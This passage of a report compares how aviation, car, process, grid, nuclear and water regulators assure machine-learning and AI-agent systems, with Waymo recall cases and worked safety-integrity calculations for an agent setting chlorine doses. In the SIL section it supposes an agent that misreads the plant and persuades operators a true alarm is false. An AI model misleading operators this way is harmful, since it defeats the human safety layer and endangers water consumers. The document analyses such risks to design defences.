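Approvals have been slow. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first case, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until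 2050.

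## How does the car industry assure software that is updated after sale?

Car makers update their software far more often than aircraft makers do, and they send many of the updates over the air to cars already sold. The industry has therefore had to decide what an approval means for a product that keeps changing. It has also deployed machine learning in public service far more widely than aviation has, with thousands of driverless taxis in American cities.

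### Grading a hazard

The basic standard is ISO 26262, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. Engineers list the ways a function could misbehave, combine each with a driving situation, and give every combination three grades:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that are probably or certainly fatal).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in that situation. E4 means more than about a tenth of its operating time.
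- Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and reflects how likely the driver or other people nearby are to prevent the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them would manage it, at C3 fewer than 90%.

The grades together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard gives the combinations in a table, but anyone can reproduce it by adding the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough. Here is how a team might grade a car that brakes when nobody has asked it to:

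| What the car does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fully at motorway speed with traffic behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Brakes briefly and moderately in the same traffic | S2 | E4 | C2 | 8 | B |
| Brakes fully at walking pace in a car park | S1 | E3 | C2 | 6 | None |

A safety goal takes the level of its worst row, so "the car must not brake hard without a valid request" gets level D. At that level, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would still have up to three such failures a year between them. For software, as in aviation, the level sets how rigorous the work must be rather than a failure rate, and at level D the standard highly recommends MC/DC coverage.

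A simple, separate limiter might save developers work. Suppose a camera system requests emergency braking, and the limiter reduces every request to brief, moderate braking. The camera software can then cause nothing worse than the outcome in the second row, so its developers may be able to work to level B. The limiter has to meet level D because it now prevents the worst outcome. ISO 26262, like ARP4754A in aviation, permits this division only if the two parts are independent. A water company relies on the same division when it puts fixed limits on the doses an AI agent can set.

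Controllability is the weakest of the three grades because it depends on predicting what people will do. Boeing's engineers made such a prediction about how pilots would respond to MCAS. The grade for a driverless car can't rely on a driver inside it to step in, though the driver behind may still be able to brake. In a plant, the comparable assumption is that an operator will notice a bad set-point in time. A team that grades an agent on that assumption should test it on a night shift.

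### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 doesn't cover accidents in which nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a car might brake hard because its radar mistakes a steel bridge for a stopped lorry. The driver behind could then hit the car even though the radar works to specification and the software follows its requirements.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, fills the gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that arises because the design isn't good enough for some situation or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the bridge, that turn a limitation of the design into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. For the known dangerous ones, they improve the design or keep the car out of those situations.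 The unknown dangerous ones are harder to address, because engineers can only search for them with simulations, track tests and many miles on varied roads. Developers then have to argue that any they haven't found are rare enough to accept.

Most of what can go wrong with a language-model agent is of this second type. An agent that misreads an alarm log and proposes operating the wrong valve hasn't broken down, so a search for faulty components would find nothing.

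ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It sets out a life cycle for the AI component, in which developers derive its safety requirements from those of the vehicle, specify and check the data sets, test how the trained model handles new inputs, monitor it on the road, and present all of this as a safety argument. The data have their own life cycle, because a gap in the training set can cause failures much as a coding error does in ordinary software. If a team finds that the model misses pedestrians in heavy rain, it can trace the weakness to a lack of rainy pictures, add some and retrain. A car maker can do this itself or require its supplier to do it, but a utility that rents a language model can do neither.

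### A safety case with measurements attached

UL 4600 takes a different approach from the ISO standards. UL, a US safety-standards body, first published it in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case that must address long lists of topics in the standard, from sensor faults and bad weather to maintenance staff and passengers. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or number of test miles. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case's argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

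That freedom means a company could write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous car. UL 4600 counters this partly with safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement to a particular claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

A developer might claim that its car recognises a closed freeway lane and stays out of it. It might support the claim with 10,000 simulated closures and a week on a test track, and set a threshold of one wrong entry per 10 million freeway miles. If the fleet then drives 5 million freeway miles and enters four closed lanes, the rate is eight times the threshold. The developer has to improve the software or narrow the claim, for instance to "the car stays off freeways", and then work out what else in the safety case depended on the original claim.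 Ordinary performance figures, such as how many trips end on time, don't show whether a safety claim has failed, because no safety claim depends on them.

Indicators of this kind would suit an AI agent well. A claim such as "the agent never proposes a chlorine dose outside the safe range" is easy to check against logs, and an operator can keep checking it after the supplier changes the model.

### How UN Regulation 156 handles an update

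The standards above are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The main legal rules on updates come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has been in force since 22 January 2021. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, meaning the procedures by which it identifies, assesses, secures, delivers and records updates. An approval authority or its appointed test body audits the system and issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years.
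2. The manufacturer gives the approved software an identification number, the RXSWIN. In an example from UL, steering comes under UN Regulation 79, so the number starts with "RX79" and continues with an identifier for that version of the steering software.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer works out which vehicles can take it and whether it affects anything that the authority has approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one before the update goes out. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release it without asking.
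4. The manufacturer protects the update against tampering and tells the owner about it. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.
5. The manufacturer keeps records from which an authority can later establish what software each number stood for, and how the manufacturer reached its decision on each update.

itemis, a German software firm, points out that these duties also cover updates that a mechanic installs by cable, and that auditors nearly always examine the update system together with the manufacturer's cybersecurity system, which a sister regulation requires. An amended version of the regulation is on its way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a record of the working group's papers, manufacturers will need an identification number for every approval that they assess during an update, unless they don't plan to update that system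 at all.

This arrangement saves the authority work because it approves the manufacturer's procedure once and then sees only the updates that matter, but the manufacturer decides which updates those are. That decision is fairly easy for a new radio menu but much harder for a retrained neural network that recognises lane markings, because retraining may change the car's behaviour in ways no engineer intended. Regulation 156 specifies who must make the assessment and what records to keep, but leaves the technical method to the manufacturer. It also requires a new assessment for each update, whereas some medical regulators will agree to a plan for future changes in advance.

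A utility could copy much of this now. It would need an identifier for each release of its agent, a written decision on what the release affects, and a way to restore the previous release. Restoring it depends on the supplier still offering the previous model.

### Approval before sale, or recall after it

Regulation 156 is part of a system called type approval, under which a car must be approved before anyone may sell it. A European manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and its documents to an approval authority in one country. Once that authority has approved the type, other countries in the scheme accept the approval, and the manufacturer certifies that each car it produces matches the type.

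In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before sale. After sale, NHTSA can buy and test cars, investigate complaints and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds such a defect itself must report it and fix it at no cost to the owner. Federal standards don't specify how well an automated system must drive, so manufacturers can release new driving software without federal approval.

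A company may finish fixing a software fault before it files the recall report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns driverless cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company. In some circumstances, the cars had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the corrected software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

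Type approval requires the manufacturer to prove safety before anyone is exposed to the risk. But regulators have to write the tests in advance, which is difficult for a technology whose failures surprise its developers. Recall doesn't require regulators to predict failures, but it relies on somebody noticing the defect, and some defects are noticed only after someone is injured. Recall also suits products that fail one at a time, such as cars, where a defect can hurt the people in and around the vehicle. A defective AI agent that controls chemical dosing could affect every household on a water network before anyone filed a report.

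### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a global technical regulation that countries with self-certification can write into their own law.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. The draft applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

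Earlier UN rules mostly specified tests, such as stopping within a set distance at a given speed with a given obstacle. The new ones rely on argument and process, much like UL 4600. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case arguing that the system can handle the whole task of driving. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report what it finds. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN Regulation in similar terms.

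The part of the rules that matters most for a product that changes between releases is unfinished. In May 2026, the working group's list of remaining tasks still included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring vehicles in service (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, supports the rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

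### Robotaxis, one stage at a time

Waymo's cars are a well-documented example of a machine-learning system gaining physical control in stages. Google started the project in 2009, and for years a test driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. In 2018 California gave Waymo permission to test with nobody behind the wheel. Automotive Fleet reported at the time that the permit covered parts of five towns in Silicon Valley and that Waymo planned to widen the area as it gained confidence.

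Driverless rides for the public began in Phoenix in 2020 and spread to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Public riders in three of those regions could first take freeways in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

California's regulations require a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and the company must also prepare a safety case. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions without withdrawing the permit. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies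 then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge for rides. The commission approved one Waymo filing in August, six and a half months after the company submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

Few companies get past testing with a driver. An analysis for the California Assembly listed 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, reached deployment but later lost both of its driverless permits.

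Meeting the mileage minimum proves little by itself. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have roughly a one-in-five chance of an injury crash in 50,000 miles. A company could complete the phase with no injury crashes and still be several times worse than that driver. Statistical proof would require far more miles, so at this point assurance has to come mainly from the safety case.

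### What the mileage shows

Waymo's later record is much stronger. The company's own analysis, which Waymo publishes with the underlying data, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
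| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had over 1,000. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires by law. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with injuries to allow for unreported crashes.

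The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies had to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

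So the case that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets is a good one. It has three limits that bear on other uses of AI:

- Waymo pools all its software releases, since smaller samples would weaken the statistics. A bad release could hide in the average. The company says that it judges each new release by separate tests and a safety case.
- The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles.
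- There are still too few miles for a conclusion about deaths alone.

### The freeway suspension

Problems on the freeways began within six months. Waymo cars drove into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Because nothing had broken, this is a clear example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers. Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June and later resumed the rides.

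The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two that prompted the authorities to act. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

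California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

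The low injury rate is compatible with the ban because the rate covers city streets over several years, while the ban concerns a single weakness in a newly added environment. A good record at one stage is weak evidence of safety at the next, even when the same software drives the same car. Similarly, a year of good pump schedules would not be enough reason for a utility to let an agent set the chlorine dose.

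Staging limited the damage. According to Waymo, the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and the authorities acted on them without waiting for a crash. Because the permit allowed partial restrictions, rides on ordinary streets could continue. Waymo had handled flooded roads in the same way earlier in the year, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while a permanent remedy was being developed (NHTSA, 2026). An operating domain can be restricted quickly, without knowing why the model went wrong.

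Waymo found the defect, reported it, released a fix and resumed service, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. Whatever tests Waymo used to judge the fix did not predict how it would perform on the road.

### What a power or water plant lacks

Waymo can produce this kind of evidence because it has thousands of similar cars running similar software, so the miles one car drives in Phoenix are some evidence of how the others will perform there. Even a large water utility has only a handful of treatment plants. Waterworks also differ in their source water, pipes, tanks and controllers, so a year of good performance by an agent at one is weaker evidence of how it would perform at another.

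Minor crashes are also frequent enough to track. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. These crashes harm almost nobody, but counting them along with more serious ones shows within months whether something is getting worse. Serious dosing errors at water treatment works are much rarer. If each works run by people has one every 20 years, 50 works will have two or three a year in total, and it would take many years to show that an agent had halved the rate.

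Automated cars can be compared with human drivers because police forces have recorded crashes for decades and states estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps a similar count of how often control-room staff choose poor set-points, let alone how often a colleague corrects one minutes later. A utility that wants to claim its agent is better than its operators would first have to measure how well the operators perform.

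Waymo owns its cars and controls the driving software, so it can tell which version each car runs and change all of them within days. Most utilities would rent the model behind their agent, so they might not have that control. A robotaxi in difficulty can also usually pull over, which only delays its passenger, whereas a town needs water all the time. A waterworks can fall back on its conventional controllers if staff keep them working and remember how to run the plant with them.

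Running the same software in every car is an advantage for the car industry, but it becomes a risk when a supplier sells the same agent to many utilities. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same lane closure because they all ran the same software. If seven waterworks installed the same faulty release on the same night, the result would be a common-cause failure across seven towns.

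A plant can count small events of its own, such as proposed doses the PLC rejects, readings close to an alarm limit, and recommendations an operator overrules. These could serve as safety performance indicators from the first day of a trial. Their value depends on how closely they relate to the accidents that matter, and a plant with few accidents has little data to test that relationship.

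## What must a power, water or nuclear operator already show?

Infrastructure operators already have to follow safety rules, though few of these rules mention AI. Process plants follow standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on automatic equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. Grid operators and nuclear plants also answer to regulators with legal powers over software changes, while US water utilities have to show much less.

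### Layers of protection

IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, to plants that process chemicals, fuels and similar materials. Waterworks can also use IEC 61511, but often no law requires them to.

Engineers who follow these standards treat protection as a series of layers. In chlorine dosing, for example, the ordinary control system normally keeps the dose near its set-point. If it fails, an alarm sounds and an operator can stop the dosing pump. If the operator doesn't, a safety instrumented system stops the pump automatically. If that fails too, the utility can only flush the pipes and tell customers not to drink the water.

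One safety instrumented system may perform several functions, such as stopping the pump when chlorine is high and closing a valve when flow is low. According to ISA (2024), a professional society for automation engineers, each function has its own integrity target, based on a study of the hazards.

A team may count a layer of protection only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem, so an alarm that uses the same chlorine analyser as the controller doesn't count.

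### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and 61511 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Most functions in a process plant have to act no more than once a year, and their grade depends on the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the grade depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use |
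|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to pump switch. A logic unit sold as "SIL 3 capable" doesn't make a function SIL 3 if the analyser that feeds it is often wrong. The failure probabilities set for each level mostly concern hardware that wears out or breaks. For software, as in aviation and the car industry, the level determines how rigorously developers must work.

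### A chlorine overdose, worked through

Suppose a utility decides that a dangerous overdose may reach customers at most 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Its engineers estimate that ordinary control starts an overdose 0.1 times a year, and that the alarm and the operator fail to stop it one time in ten. The automatic shut-off then has to act 0.01 times a year, and its permitted chance of failure follows:

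0.1 per year × 0.1 × chance that the shut-off fails = 0.00001 per year

The shut-off is allowed to fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the strictest end of SIL 2. The starting figure of 0.1 a year is about the lowest the utility may claim, because the limit for an ordinary controller is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year.

Now suppose an AI agent takes over the set-point and starts an overdose once a year. Nothing about the shut-off has changed, but it must now be ten times as reliable:

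| Situation | Overdoses started per year | Alarm and operator fail | Shut-off may fail | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Agent sets the dose | 1 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| Agent sets the dose and operators rely on its account of the plant | 1 | Every time | 1 time in 100,000 | SIL 4 |

The last row is pessimistic, but it shows what happens when the agent both adds demands and undermines a layer. If operators learn about the plant mainly from the agent's summaries, an agent that has misread the chlorine level may also persuade them that the alarm is false. IEC 61511 tells designers to avoid SIL 4 wherever they reasonably can and to change the process instead.

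Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 costs money. Suppose the shut-off develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average and staff test it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the shut-off is out of action about a thousandth of the time. Testing it every five weeks would cut this to one ten-thousandth, but IEC 61511 generally expects duplicate equipment at SIL 3 as well. If one hidden fault in twenty disables both sets of equipment at once (a common-cause failure), a pair tested yearly fails about one time in 20,000, and these shared faults cause nearly all of those failures.

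The utility could instead set fixed dose limits in the PLC, which would stop many of the agent's mistakes. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for protection built into ordinary control equipment. The agent's 0.9 extra overdoses a year would fall to 0.09, and adding the original 0.1 would bring the total to 0.19. The shut-off could then fail no more than about once in every 1,900 times it is needed, which still requires SIL 3 because the original design had no margin.

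IEC 61511 also requires plants to record how often each safety function has to act and to compare the count with the design assumption. A plant that follows the standard can therefore notice if an agent triggers safety functions more often than expected. This may take a long time, since even at one overdose a year staff have few events to count. The estimate also applies to only one release of the agent, since a new release may start overdoses more or less often.

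### What the functional safety standards say about AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, grades software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). It marks AI that corrects faults in a running system as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and developers who use it anyway must justify their choice. This entry reflects ideas about self-repairing software that are older than today's machine learning. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, a German body for occupational safety standards, concluded in 2022 that IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI.

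KAN added that the revision then under way was not planned to cover AI either. The draft third edition went to a vote in 2025, with publication planned for 7 September 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The consultancy Gofore (2025) lists the edition's main changes, including rules on data communication, clearer requirements for development tools, and techniques for keeping one piece of software from interfering with another. The last of these could help where an agent shares a computer with other software, but they don't show whether the agent's decisions are good.

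A separate technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024), fills part of the gap. It informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. According to the contents list at Standards Australia, an annex examines whether the software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 apply to AI.

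TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing methods can deal with it. One category of use is AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The chlorine agent belongs there because it changes how often the shut-off has to act. The most difficult class of technology is the one for which nobody can yet name a sufficient set of properties and checks, and a large language model is hard to place in any other. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

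The planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, lists the same three areas of use and says that engineers should apply Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

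For now, the one well-supported way for a utility to follow recognised standards is to treat the agent as an untrusted part of ordinary control, assume it will fail fairly often, and rely on a conventional safety function to catch the failures.

### Change control on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million per day. The standard closest to release control is CIP-010, whose fourth version took effect in October 2022.

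CIP-010 is one of a family of cybersecurity standards for computer systems whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The standards set the strictest requirements for large control centres. An agent that sends switching commands would meet the 15-minute criterion, but a tool that reviews the next day's outages, such as CAISO's, might not.

Suppose a large control centre runs an agent on its own servers and wants to install a new release. CIP-010 requires the centre to keep a baseline for each system, listing its operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. The new release changes the baseline, so someone has to authorise it. Before installing it, staff work out which security controls it could affect, check where the software came from and that nobody has altered it, and test it in an environment that resembles the real one.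 Afterwards they confirm that the controls still work, and they update the baseline within 30 days. They also check for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days.

This is a good way to track what is running, and it would give each release an identity and a documented record. The tests, however, check whether the change has weakened cybersecurity, for example by opening a network port. An agent that switches lines less competently than its predecessor could pass them all. And if a supplier hosts the model elsewhere and replaces it there, no file in the control centre changes, so the 35-day check would miss the replacement.

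Other NERC standards require transmission operators to assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes and to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis behind those assessments. The people on shift must hold a NERC certificate. A transmission operator may use AI for the analysis but still has the duty to keep the grid stable. NERC can therefore hold a utility responsible for a bad decision, but it has no procedure for judging the AI agent that suggested it.

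NERC has approached AI mainly through study and education. The American Public Power Association reports that a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations links interest in AI to the grid's growing complexity. In March, NERC's regional body for Texas held a public talk on the main types of model, examples from grid operations and ways to reduce the risks (Texas RE, 2026). Neither the paper nor the talk adds a requirement to the mandatory standards.

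### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have more control over individual changes than any other authority in this section. A US plant may change its equipment without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change passes the tests in the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59. It needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or could make safety equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed before.

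That second condition is difficult for a language model to meet. When a plant replaces an analogue controller with a simple digital one, it can list the ways the new controller might fail. Nobody can list an agent's possible failures, yet a plant that installs an agent would have to argue that none of them leads to a new kind of result. It would be easier to restrict what the agent can affect.

10 CFR 50.54 also limits who may operate a reactor. Only licensed operators, or trainees they supervise, may handle controls that directly affect the reactor's power. Other equipment that could affect the power may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. An AI agent can't hold a licence, so it has little scope under this rule to change reactor power on its own.

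In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It set no new requirements. The three regulators proposed to judge an application by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. They expected developers to start from established engineering principles, such as defence in depth, and to consider the whole system around the model, because it is hard to predict how an AI component will fail or how often. They also wanted plans for the model's entire life, including how its owner will detect a decline in performance.

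A month later, Southwest Research Institute completed a study for the NRC of where existing guidance might not fit AI. The gaps it identified included guides written on the assumption that a person performs an action, and test programmes for new plants that make no provision for AI. In May 2025 a presidential order required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months. The order was mainly meant to speed up licensing and did not create a route for approving AI in reactor control.

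Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two separate bodies of evidence for computer-based safety systems, an approach other industries could borrow. The developer shows that it followed good practice at every stage, and then a different team examines and tests the finished product. An operator using a rented language model could provide only the independent tests.

Nuclear operators have started with uses that avoid these questions. In late 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool that searches the large stock of technical documents at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool is not connected to the plant's controls, though a wrong answer could still mislead an engineer.

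### Drinking water in the United States

US drinking-water law focuses on water quality. Where a utility treats river or lake water, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires that the chlorine level entering the network not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The maximum of 4 milligrams per litre applies to the annual average, so a severe one-day overdose might not breach it. Both limits apply whatever controls the dosing pump, and neither requires evidence about the software.

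States handle most of the supervision. They license operators, inspect waterworks every few years and normally approve plans for new or substantially altered treatment plants. States differ on whether a new control program counts as a substantial alteration, so a waterworks that replaced its set-point software with an agent, but made no physical changes, might not need to submit anything.

The "Ten States Standards", which ten US states publish with Ontario, come closest to an approval process for automation. Under their policy on running surface-water plants without staff present, the owner submits an engineering report that identifies the plant's critical features. Major alarms must shut the plant down automatically, staff must be able to run everything by hand, and the owner must deliberately trigger faults to show that the protection works. The policy predates AI agents, but most of it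 would suit them. It is a recommendation unless a state adopts it.

Cybersecurity rules for water systems are less demanding than those for the grid. Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to repeat the assessment every five years. The utility certifies to the EPA that it has done the assessment but doesn't submit it. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections. Three states and two water associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. No federal rule requires a water utility to keep a baseline of its control software or to test a new version before installing it.

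### The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

The most specific official advice on AI in operational technology (OT) is a December 2025 document by CISA and eight partner agencies. It covers language models and agents, and its firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and that language models can invent plausible but false information.

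CISA does not define a safety decision. In the document, "safety" means physical safety, and the examples include systems that deliver chemical agents, so setting a chlorine dose seems to qualify whenever a wrong dose could make people ill. It is less clear whether setting a pump schedule qualifies, because a bad schedule usually wastes electricity but could also leave the fire brigade without water pressure.

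The guidance stops short of banning AI from control. It advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and warns that with such systems trouble can escalate before staff notice. Several of its recommendations would help an operator whose supplier keeps changing the model:

- The contract should let the operator switch AI features on and off, and should oblige the supplier to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.
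- Data should flow out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection inwards.
- Logs should record the AI under an identity of its own, distinct from any person or ordinary machine.
- The operator should define performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Testing should begin on dedicated equipment and move to more realistic set-ups, including real controllers, before the AI reaches the working plant. CISA also recommends regularly updating models with new plant data, after validating them in simulation. An aviation regulator would treat every update as something new that needs assurance, but CISA doesn't specify how much evidence an update needs.

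It acknowledges that operators have little to measure themselves against. Current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and AI systems may fail to meet the strict safety standards of operational technology (OT). Every recommendation is voluntary, according to the disclaimer, and none overrides an existing legal duty.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

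These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. One reason given in the law is that technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards that providers could use to show compliance had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

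An infrastructure system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and user must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could affect town-run waterworks.

Most of the argument will be about what counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

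In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a narrower reading. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft covers only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and excludes systems that merely inform staff or optimise performance. The operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same agent could be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one.

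The Commission's examples for water and energy show how fine the distinctions are:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
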